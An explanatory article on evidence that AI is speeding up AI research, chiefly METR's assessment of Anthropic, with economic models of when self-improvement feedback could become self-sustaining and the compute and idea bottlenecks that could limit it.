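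Anthropic's estimate was similar. In its public risk report in August, it said the speed-up from AI had "not yet" reached a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

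The agreement between the two estimates lends them some support, but both rely on Anthropic's data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free AI use for the project. Anthropic also offered a job to one team member, who declined it, and a colleague without that conflict of interest reviewed the team member's work. If anything, METR's expectations favored a lower estimate. Mowshowitz notes that its staff had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

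### Was it AI, or more computing power?

METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If progress rose to 1.9 times the old rate, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. METR calls this guess substantially uncertain and thinks that other causes mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

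The obvious alternative explanation for faster progress is faster growth in training compute, because models trained with more computing power are usually better. Growth at the same rate as before would not explain it, because a company that triples its training compute every year adds about the same amount to progress each year. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data on training compute and is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports this.

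That leaves the computing power used for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips, because an idea is worth little until someone tests it. He estimates that accounting for this computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

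Greenblatt's formula shows why. If labour and research compute both double, labour multiplies software progress by 2^0.55 = 1.46 and compute multiplies it by 2^0.45 = 1.37, for a combined factor of 2. In proportional terms, labour supplies 55 per cent of the gain. Applying this to METR's 80 per cent would leave AI with a share of 44 per cent.

Whether to subtract the compute depends on the question. If Anthropic bought more chips for experiments because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was an indirect cause of the resulting acceleration. But AI alone could not have produced the same acceleration, and a shortage of chips would have limited it. The objection also assumes that research compute grew along with AI's help.

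A change in how companies train models could be another cause. Epoch AI found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, had improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models on three measures of capability, but it found no acceleration on a fourth. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, before the first reasoning models came out, so part of the later increase may reflect a slow starting period. METR says an unusually slow historical rate is one reason its estimate could be too high.

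Evidence about OpenAI suggests that Anthropic isn't the only company whose AI development has sped up. On 24 November, METR reported that a measure of how badly OpenAI's models predict text had fallen several times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Larger training runs also improve prediction, so the cause of the faster fall is unclear.

Outsiders can't determine the causes because Anthropic redacted much of the relevant evidence, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it. But METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it, so releasing it might start a dispute instead of settling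 the question.

Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check of how it divides its compute between improving capabilities and working on safety. METR admits that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Cotra's extrapolation

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) draws much larger conclusions from the assessment. She works at METR but had no part in the project and did not see the redacted evidence. She makes inferences about the researchers from the models.

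| Step | Increase required |
|---|---|
| Models improve faster | 2 times |
| Software progress has to make up the difference, because training compute grows as before | 2 to 3 times |
| Researchers' labour has to rise by the square of that, because experiments need chips as well as people | 4 to 9 times |
| Researchers now need still more help, because the easier ideas have gone | About 10 times |

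If software normally supplies half of progress, it has to speed up threefold to double the overall rate. If it supplies two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it. She squares the software speed-up to get the labour required, which assumes that labour and experimental compute are equally important. Tripling the rate of software progress without extra compute therefore requires nine times the labour.

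She defines a tenfold uplift as each researcher working as if ten days passed inside the office for every day outside it. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would duplicate one another's work and spend time coordinating. She points out that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times from internal models.

Cotra then considers what happens if the feedback from better models to faster research compounds. She concludes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year. That conclusion depends heavily on how fast the acceleration compounds.

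The next table gives an invented example in which models start out improving at twice the old rate. It shows how long Anthropic would need to make the progress that would have taken ten more years at the old rate.

| What happens to the pace | Time needed |
|---|---|
| It stays at twice the old rate | 60 months |
| It doubles after every two old years' worth of progress | 23 months |
| It doubles after one old year's worth, then after two more, then after four more | 20 months |
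| It doubles after every one old year's worth of progress | 12 months |

In the last row, the first year's worth of progress at the old pace takes six months, the next takes three, and the total approaches twelve months but never reaches it. Nobody knows whether superintelligence would take more or less than ten years of progress at the old pace. But all four rows start with the doubling that METR found.

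METR's main estimate compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after it, so a single lasting improvement in methods could produce the same result as a process that keeps compounding. Other evidence suggests that AI's contribution is still growing. According to Kwa, Anthropic's code per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This evidence makes compounding plausible but gives little idea of how strong it is.

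Tadepalli's argument also weakens the case for a tenfold labour uplift. If experimental compute rose in proportion to labour, a 2.5-fold to threefold increase in software progress would require only 2.5 to 3 times the labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. A smaller speed-up also implies a lower uplift. If models are improving 1.4 times as fast, software progress has to be 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and squaring this gives a labour uplift of about 2.6 to 3.2, close to what Kwa inferred from the code.

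The staff's estimate of 12 times only weakly supports Cotra's figure, since it has all the usual problems of self-reports and may measure speed rather than value. Her allowance for ideas getting harder to find also weakens the extrapolation. If researchers already need more help just to maintain the new pace, they will need even more to increase it. Whether AI can supply that help fast enough depends on the strength of the feedback, which can't be determined from the past year's pace alone.

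### Have discoveries become more frequent?

If AI has made researchers much more productive, discoveries outside the laboratories might be speeding up too. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) collected public records up to August 2026 and looked for changes in their slope.

| Field | Examples | METR's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerabilities | OpenSSL, a widely used security library, disclosed 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by 5 August 2026 | Sharp acceleration |
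| Mathematics | New combinatorics papers on the main preprint site rose from 377 in January to 743 in July | Some acceleration, but hard to measure |
| Optimisation | The chess program Stockfish kept improving at about its usual 50 rating points a year | No clear acceleration |

More discoveries don't always mean more value. According to the security firm VulnCheck, cited by METR, the number of disclosed vulnerabilities grew by 45 per cent between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the number known to have been exploited grew by 10 per cent. The gap may exist because attackers haven't caught up yet, but many of the additional flaws may also matter less. Of the 15 flaws in the download tool cURL that METR linked to AI, 12 were low severity.

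METR counted three mathematics problems from well-known lists that AI helped solve or partly solve in 2026. It called this weak evidence of acceleration, because mathematicians solve such problems too rarely to establish a normal rate.

Optimisation is the closest of the three fields to AI research, and METR finds the lack of acceleration there puzzling. One of its seven series follows a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. AI's five recorded contributions made up a fairly small share of the total improvement. However, progress sped up in September 2025, and some competitors may have used AI without mentioning it. In another competition, to train an image classifier, an AI system beat the previous record by about 23 per cent, which was not unusual by past standards.

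Secrecy could explain part of the puzzle, because a company that finds a better way to train models has good reason to keep it to itself. METR thinks unpublished discoveries of this kind may well be accelerating. Anthropic has also limited how much its public Fable 5 model helps with building frontier language models, so competitors may not have the same help as Anthropic's staff. The public record is therefore poor evidence against a speed-up inside Anthropic, but it does count against the idea that any researcher with a good model now makes discoveries ten times as fast.

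Spending on AI may matter as much as its ability. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and METR suggests that heavy spending on AI could account for the surge there. Paying for a similar effort on one of the optimisation problems would test this. If the records then fell much faster, it would mean that the public figures up to August reflected where people chose to use AI rather than what it could do.

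## When would AI progress sustain its own acceleration?

Better AI makes AI research easier, but each improvement also leaves one fewer idea to discover. Progress keeps accelerating on its own only if the first effect is stronger. Economists modeled the depletion of ideas long before AI could do research. Cunningham and colleagues add the effect of better AI on research and derive a condition that AI companies could test with their own data.

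### When ideas get harder to find

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed a model in which the pace of discovery depends on how many people do research and how much they have already discovered. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a company needs less training compute to reach the same capability. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of about 700. If A is algorithmic efficiency and L is the number of researchers, then:

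improvement per year = L^λ × A^ε

Each exponent is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. ε describes how past progress affects new progress.

Suppose λ is 1 and ε is 0.4 (invented figures). Once algorithms are twice as efficient, the same researchers make 2^0.4 = 1.32 times as much improvement per year as before. Maintaining the same percentage growth rate would require twice as much improvement, so the rate falls by about a third. To prevent that, the company needs 52 per cent more researchers every time efficiency doubles.

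Real industries look like this example. Cunningham and colleagues report that Nicholas Bloom and others found ε well below 1 in fields from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress took more and more research. Studies of software and AI algorithms also found that past progress alone could not sustain an acceleration.

### Adding AI to the research staff

AI gives past progress a second way to affect new progress. More efficient algorithms produce more capable models, which help to improve the algorithms further. The strength of this loop is the product of its two elasticities. If a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms raises capability by 2 per cent, and a 1 per cent increase in capability raises the yearly improvement in algorithms by 0.25 per cent, the loop contributes 2 × 0.25 = 0.5.

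The total effect of past progress is the sum of the two routes, here 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. The growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by A. When A rises by 1 per cent, the improvement rises by 0.9 per cent but the number it is divided by rises by 1 per cent, so growth slows slightly. For growth to speed up, the sum has to exceed one:

ε + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on improvement) > 1

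The table shows what happens if staff and computing power never increase and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| Sum of the elasticities | Months for each successive doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | Progress slows down |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | Self-sustaining acceleration |

In the last row, all the doublings together take less than 41 months, so efficiency would become infinite in the fourth year. That happens only because the example keeps the elasticities constant. Cunningham and colleagues expect them to change, which could produce a "growth spurt" that later fades. For example, suppose training a model takes two equally large calculations and AI can speed up only one of them. Even an infinite speed-up would only double overall efficiency, and the loop would weaken as efficiency approached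 that limit.

The condition covers only capabilities that help with AI research, so AI could keep getting better at optimising algorithms while improving much less at other work, such as settling insurance claims. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and that it would probably extend to mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check.

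### Does each point pay for the next one?

To put numbers on the condition, Cunningham and colleagues combine researchers, chips for experiments and chips for running AI into a single measure of research effort. Subtracting ε from both sides of the condition and dividing by 1 − ε leaves three factors:

return to research × research gain from capability × capability gain from algorithms > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent. When growth is steady, the return equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. The paper puts both growth rates at about threefold a year, so the return is ln(3)/ln(3) = 1.

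The last factor comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models trained with 1 per cent more compute score about 0.065 points higher on the index, and the paper assumes that 1 per cent better algorithms raise the score by the same amount. The paper defines capability as the exponential of the ECI, so the elasticity is 6.5.

The middle factor is then the increase in research effort from one more ECI point. Suppose a new model scores one point higher and raises research effort by 15.4 per cent. With a return of 1, algorithms become 15.4 per cent more efficient, which adds 0.154 × 6.5 = 1 point. The first point therefore produces a second, so progress can continue without more staff or chips. The threshold is a gain in research effort of about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to it had made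 its research 15 per cent more productive.

The paper estimates the actual gain from a longer period. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out with Claude Code in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Over that period, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in their own work, which comes to ln(4)/16 = 0.087, or about 9 per cent per point. Each point therefore generated about 0.56 of another point.

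Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration over this period. They consider a fourfold uplift very likely an overestimate, and people are only part of research effort. By Greenblatt's formula, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55, a fourfold gain for researchers multiplies research output by only 2.1, or about 5 per cent per point. To reach the threshold over 16 points, research effort would have had to rise nearly twelvefold. (These percentages are natural logarithms, so 15.4 per cent per point is an ordinary increase of 16.6 per cent.)

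But 9 per cent is an average over all 16 points, and the most recent points may have added more. If uplift doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be ln(2)/4, or 17 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Two pieces of evidence suggest that the gain has been rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 increased the help researchers got from AI far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

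### How easily the conclusion could change

The result depends on three uncertain inputs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares published estimates of the return to research, including 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models. The next table changes one input at a time.

| Assumption | Gain per point needed | Estimated gain per point | Points generated by each point |
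|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's values | 15% | 9% | 0.56 |
| Return to research of 0.83 | 19% | 9% | 0.47 |
| Return to research of 1.89 | 8% | 9% | 1.06 |
| Twofold uplift | 15% | 4% | 0.28 |
| Fourfold uplift for people, who supply 55% of research effort | 15% | 5% | 0.31 |
| Twelvefold uplift | 15% | 16% | 1.01 |

A plausible change in the return to research alone would reverse the conclusion. Estimates of how quickly algorithms improve also vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2.5-fold improvement a year for the first stage of training at the largest scale, and a tenfold improvement a year for all of training. If the tenfold estimate is right and research effort tripled each year, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would be only 7 per cent per point.

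The figure for research effort may be too low. The paper leaves out the recent surge in chips for running AI because nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on it. Including this surge would lower the return to research and raise the threshold, unless algorithms had also begun to improve faster. The growth estimates for algorithms and effort therefore have to cover the same period.

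According to Cotra, the twelvefold row matches what Anthropic's staff have informally reported for internal models. But those models presumably score higher than Opus 4.8, so the gain is spread over more points and Anthropic may not have reached the threshold.

The elasticity of 6.5 is the best measured of the three, but it assumes that better algorithms can fully replace extra training compute. If some algorithms help only very large training runs, a company that couldn't increase its training compute would gain less from them, and each point would have to raise research effort by more. In a METR note, two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

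### Where delegation enters

The research gain per point depends on what laboratories allow a better model to do. Cunningham and colleagues take what laboratories allow as given, and list the decision to automate research as a subject for future work. The formula for partly automated jobs shows how much that decision could matter. Suppose a new model scores four points higher than the last one and does delegated work 20 times as fast as a person, up from 10 times.

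| Share of research work delegated | Output with the old model | Output with the new model | Gain per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% with both models | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1% |
| 90% with both models | 5.3 | 6.9 | 7% |
| 50% with the old model, 90% with the new one | 1.8 | 6.9 | 33% |

The models are the same in every row, but only the laboratory that delegates more work gets past 15 per cent. It may delegate more because the new model makes fewer mistakes or because someone has found a way to check the model's work with fewer resources. The laboratory might also have been able to delegate the extra work before it had the new model. In that case, attributing the gain to the model's higher ECI score would be a mistake, because the gain came from a change in management.

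Spending gives another way to estimate the gain. If a company spends its money efficiently, a 1 per cent increase in AI labour raises research effort in proportion to AI's share of research spending. To get the gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues multiply this share by a measure of how far a better model can replace running more copies of a worse one. That measure is between 0.15 and 0.3, according to estimates derived from a 2023 study. At 0.3, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the 15 per cent threshold. At 0.15, even spending the whole budget on AI would fall just short. Companies don't publish this share, but it should rise as they delegate more work to AI.

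A laboratory that raises the automated share of its work from 50 to 90 per cent can't repeat that jump, because only a tenth of the work remains. To sustain the gains, it has to keep reducing what people do. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) modelled this process before language models could do research. When every research task is essential, automating some tasks once gives a one-off gain in the model, but automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year keeps producing gains, because the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If 100 researchers share 100 tasks and AI takes over half of what remains each year, the number of researchers per remaining task rises from one to two, then four, then eight.

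This speeds up progress but doesn't cause an explosion, because the fraction automated each year stays the same. Aghion and colleagues show that automating all research tasks can make ideas grow to infinity in finite time, as long as old ideas help produce new ones. Partial automation can also do this if machines are better substitutes for people. In one of their examples, AI does half the tasks in research and half of those in the rest of the economy, and 1 per cent more ideas make research 0.5 per cent more productive. Growth then explodes if 1 per cent more ideas also raise economic output by more than 0.5 per cent.

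Tadepalli goes further and lets the speed of automation depend on AI's own progress. He objects to models in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI has to improve in two ways at once, while the numbers of researchers and chips stay fixed.

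For AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, research must improve AI in two ways, and the return to research must exceed one for each. The first is capability, which here means the share of research tasks that AI can do. If it grows too slowly, the tasks left to people hold back the rest. The second is efficiency, or how much work AI does with a given amount of inference compute. If it grows too slowly, a company has to spread the same chips over more and more tasks.

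Tadepalli divides the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research staff, which gives 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. At that ratio, doubling total research makes AI 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to sustain the next doubling.

He measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. After removing the part of the trend due to extra training compute, he estimates that doubling total research cuts the share of work left to people by a factor of about 2.5, for example from 40 to 16 per cent. The return is 3.45, well above one.

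Efficiency is more likely than capability to hold back the acceleration. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of his inputs from ranges that cover the published evidence. The capability and efficiency conditions both held in 49 per cent of the combinations, only the capability condition in 37 per cent, only the efficiency condition in 7 per cent, and neither in 7 per cent. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. Both conditions held in 85 per cent of the combinations in the fifth with the fastest efficiency growth, but in none of those in the slowest fifth. Better data on efficiency would therefore help most in determining whether both conditions hold.

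These results are compatible with the estimate of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues measure how much recent models have helped research, while Tadepalli works out where present trends would lead as automation continues. The loop could be too weak to sustain acceleration today and become strong enough later.

Tadepalli's model leaves out much of what makes delegation difficult. It assumes that a laboratory gives AI every task the AI can do whenever that raises output, and it counts a 50 per cent success rate as being able to do a task. In practice, someone has to check the work to find the half that failed. Tadepalli replies that horizons for 80 per cent success have doubled just as fast, and that his condition depends only on the growth rate. That is a good answer if checking gets easier at the same rate, but a laboratory short of reviewers will automate more slowly than the trend implies.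 The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training.

### Chips and money

The discussion so far has treated computing power as fixed. Tom Davidson put it at the centre of a 2023 report, introduced in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. In his framework, AI capabilities increase continuously with more training compute, but progress can still be very fast. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he forecast about three years between AI that could do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them, with far more capable systems within another year.

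In 2025 Davidson and Daniel Eth considered whether better software alone would let AI do enough extra research on the same chips to keep progress accelerating. In Tadepalli's comparison, their estimates of the return to research run from 1 to 4, so most of the range favours an acceleration. But the estimates assume that AI can already do all the research.

Better AI can also pay for more chips. A company with a better model earns more or raises more money, buys computing power and trains an even better model. It can spend some of the money on experiments too. Cunningham and colleagues show that, with these economic loops, the condition becomes a sum of three parts:

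core loop + loop through training compute and data + loop through research compute > 1

On the ECI, the core loop contributes 0.56 points. Suppose that one more point also raises the company's stock of chips by 3 per cent (an invented figure). Using the extra chips for training adds 0.03 × 6.5 = 0.20 points. If chips supply half of research effort, the extra research adds another 0.10.

| Increase in chips from one more point | Core loop | Through training | Through research | Total |
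|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 3% | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 5% | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1.05 |

On these assumptions, the total exceeds one when each point raises the stock of chips by about 4.5 per cent, although no single loop is strong enough on its own. AI companies' revenue has recently grown about threefold a year, but nobody knows how much of that growth came from better models. Investors also fund much of the spending based on what they expect, so a company's budget can grow before its revenue does, or shrink if investors lose confidence.

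Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this idea to a network of research sectors. Better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. Suppose that a 1 per cent advance in either sector raises further yearly improvement by 0.7 per cent in that sector and by 0.4 per cent in the other. Neither sector could sustain an acceleration alone, because 0.7 is below one. But if both advance by 1 per cent, yearly improvement in each rises by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 per cent, so growth in both speeds up.

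When there are more sectors and their effects are unequal, the paper lists all of these elasticities in a matrix. The matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of the feedback, replaces the 1.1 in the example. Growth becomes explosive if the feedback between sectors and through the economy overcomes diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues based on trends in AI progress, AI fully automates software research and does 5 per cent of the research in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years.

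The simulation suggests that software research could start an acceleration with only modest automation elsewhere. It is not a forecast of infinite growth by 2032, because software research is not yet fully automated. Davidson and colleagues add that bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. This condition resembles Tadepalli's condition for capability.

Forethought's earlier report, *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, estimates the chance that each loop could sustain an acceleration by itself: about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These figures are judgments rather than measurements. By these estimates, chip production is the loop most likely to sustain an acceleration, but it is also the slowest, because new chip factories take years to build, whereas a software improvement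 can spread in days.

### A reproduction number for AI research

A disease spreads when each infected person infects more than one other. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar reproduction number for AI improvements:

R = share of the gain that gets through × possible gain in research productivity ÷ increase in difficulty

Suppose a slightly better model could make later research 8 per cent more productive, three-quarters of this gain survives testing and review, and the next improvement is 5 per cent harder to find. R is then 0.75 × 8/5 = 1.2, and the effect of each improvement grows from one generation of models to the next. If only half the gain survives because of slow reviews and failed tests, R falls to 0.8 and the effect fades, even though the model is equally good.

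Burtsev calls the share that gets through "operational closure". A laboratory can have high closure even if its staff review AI's work, as long as they do so quickly and well. A fully autonomous system has low closure if most of its results are useless.

Burtsev notes that the threshold is closely related to the one Cunningham and colleagues derived. The increase in difficulty corresponds to 1 − ε, the shortfall that AI's help has to make up. His model also includes the time an improvement takes to lead to a better AI model. If R is 1.2, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most 20 per cent per development cycle, even with extra staff and chips. Shortening the cycle from six months to three would raise that limit to 44 per cent every six months, because two cycles would fit into that time.

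An acceleration may also end by itself. In Burtsev's main example, research gets harder as AI nears the limit of a particular approach, and difficulty doubles by the halfway point. If R starts at 2 and AI's help stays equally strong, R falls to 1 halfway to the limit and to 0.4 at 80 per cent of the way. A new kind of model could move the limit and restart the acceleration.

Several laboratories can together pass a threshold that none reaches alone, for the same reason as the software and chip sectors. The laboratories read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and use each other's models. A company that measures only its own feedback loop could therefore conclude too early that no acceleration is under way. Burtsev doesn't estimate R for any laboratory, so his paper helps define what companies should measure but doesn't predict the results.

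### Why a doubling of speed is not enough

METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast is compatible with a feedback loop far too weak to sustain itself. Suppose that growth in staff and chips would produce 10 ECI points of progress a year without any feedback. If each point leads to another half point, those 10 points lead to 5 more, then 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20 a year. Progress settles at twice the old pace, although the loop is only half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself. At the paper's estimate of 0.56, progress would settle at about 2.3 times the old pace.

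The company's progress would still slow if it stopped hiring and buying chips. METR did not observe Anthropic with fixed inputs, because the company kept expanding.

A loop above the threshold could also have produced the doubling. Burtsev shows that the effect builds slowly when R is just above one, so early self-sustaining progress can look like an ordinary speed-up. More computing power can also make progress faster without changing R. The speed of progress is therefore weak evidence of which side of the threshold a company is on, even if AI caused the whole increase.

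A more direct test would give some research teams a newer model and others an older one, with equal staff and chips, and compare how much research they complete. Cunningham and colleagues list a randomised trial of this kind among the data they would most like to have. It would be hard to detect a difference between two models one point apart, because researchers would have to distinguish a gain of 9 per cent from one of 15, and METR's first developer trial had an uncertainty range 37 percentage points wide.

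With models ten points apart, the same rates would make the newer model's teams either 2.4 or 4.7 times as productive, and that difference would be much easier to detect. But the result would again be an average over ten points. If the gain per point is rising quickly, the average could stay below the threshold for some time after the latest models have passed it.

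## What could slow or stop the feedback?

Self-sustaining feedback can still weaken later if AI research runs short of something that better AI doesn't supply. That could be chips, data, good judgment about what to try, or improvements that agents can find. It could also be time, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The evidence on most of these limits is thin, and none has clearly stopped progress so far.

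### Chips for experiments

Suppose AI gives a laboratory ten times as much research labour but no extra chips for experiments. How much research output rises depends on whether labour and chips are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if more thinking can replace experiments, for example by ruling out bad ideas beforehand, and complements if every idea needs its own test, however carefully someone has thought about it. The table shows the rise in output for this example, assuming that labour and chips start out equally important.

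| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| 2.58 (substitutes) | 4.6 | 35 | None |

Greenblatt's formula assumes an elasticity of exactly one. If the true figure is lower, research output with a fixed supply of chips has an upper limit, however many AI researchers the laboratory runs. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that an explosion would then require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI. They consider that requirement fairly implausible.

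They estimated the elasticity from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. If a company buys far more chips per researcher when chips get cheaper relative to researchers, the two are probably substitutes. Using 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, pay, chip prices and computing power, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58.

They then counted experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power, and the estimate fell to −0.10. This elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would make labour and chips strict complements.

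The same data can support both answers. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper relative to researchers, and a company buys 100 times as much of it per researcher. The company seems to be readily substituting computing power for researchers. But if its largest model now also needs 100 times as much computing power, each full-sized experiment costs ten times as much relative to a researcher's pay. The company still runs as many of these experiments per researcher as before, despite the higher price, as we would expect if experiments and researchers were complements.

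The available data don't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that their second estimate could be badly wrong because of it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, that experiments took 90 per cent of research and development compute and final training runs only 10 per cent. Using the wrong ratio does no harm if the true ratio was constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

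The disagreement is therefore about whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-sized result, a laboratory can run a thousand tests with the compute that one full-sized test would use. AI that learned to predict from ever smaller tests would loosen the limit further. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds that the slower loops through chip design and production could still drive an acceleration. Governments could also tighten the limit deliberately. Tadepalli argues that the importance of research compute at Anthropic is a reason to favour regulations that restrict such compute.

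### Gains that appear only in large models

Better algorithms might let a laboratory train better models on the chips it already has. An earlier study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where that gain came from. They replaced components of a small modern Transformer with older versions and measured how much more computing power it needed to perform equally well. Most components made less than a twofold difference, and all of them together less than tenfold. After adding other innovations from published research, the team could explain a gain of less than 100-fold in small models.

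Most of the rest seems to come from improvements that help larger models more. The team compared Transformers with LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2023, the team estimated that the switch to Transformers reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 352. A better rule for dividing computing power between a bigger model and more training text reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. These two changes account for 88 per cent of the gain the team could explain, measured in logarithms.

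Cunningham and colleagues report Gundlach's estimates of algorithmic progress as 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of about 8-fold and 98-fold. If this pattern continues, a company that can't enlarge its training runs will also get less from its algorithms.

However, the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation. The explained gain is also only 3,360-fold, well short of 22,000-fold. At a small, fixed scale, the training needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019, or 2.5-fold a year, which is as fast as Gundlach's frontier rate. Some of that gain may not carry over to other models because people tuned their methods for that one target, but there is evidently more room to improve small models than 1.5-fold a year suggests.

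Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and that can't continue indefinitely. A company that spends $50 billion a year and triples its spending annually would be spending $36 trillion a year after six years, more than the United States produces in a year. Local opposition to data centres could limit growth sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

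### When agents run out of improvements they can find

Even when an agent can improve a program more than a person can for $1,000, running the agent twice in practice produces much less than twice the improvement. Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty explain this with an apple-picking model, in which agents can reach only some of the apples on the tree.

In an invented example, a program has 100 possible improvements worth 1 per cent each, and an agent can find only 10 of them. It finds half of those 10 with the first $1,000, half of the rest with the next $1,000, and so on. A person can find any of the 100, at $2,500 each. The agent is far ahead after $1,000, with five improvements, but it can never find more than ten, so the person overtakes it at about $25,000. Earlier work by people doesn't change this comparison, because they draw on all the improvements, but earlier work by agents does,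 because it uses up the ones agents can find.

METR (2026) defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which people catch up with it. It measured this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that a further 1 per cent improvement takes a person about 16 hours, which costs roughly $2,500. It then ran six agents, starting from a record of about 86 seconds set in March 2026.

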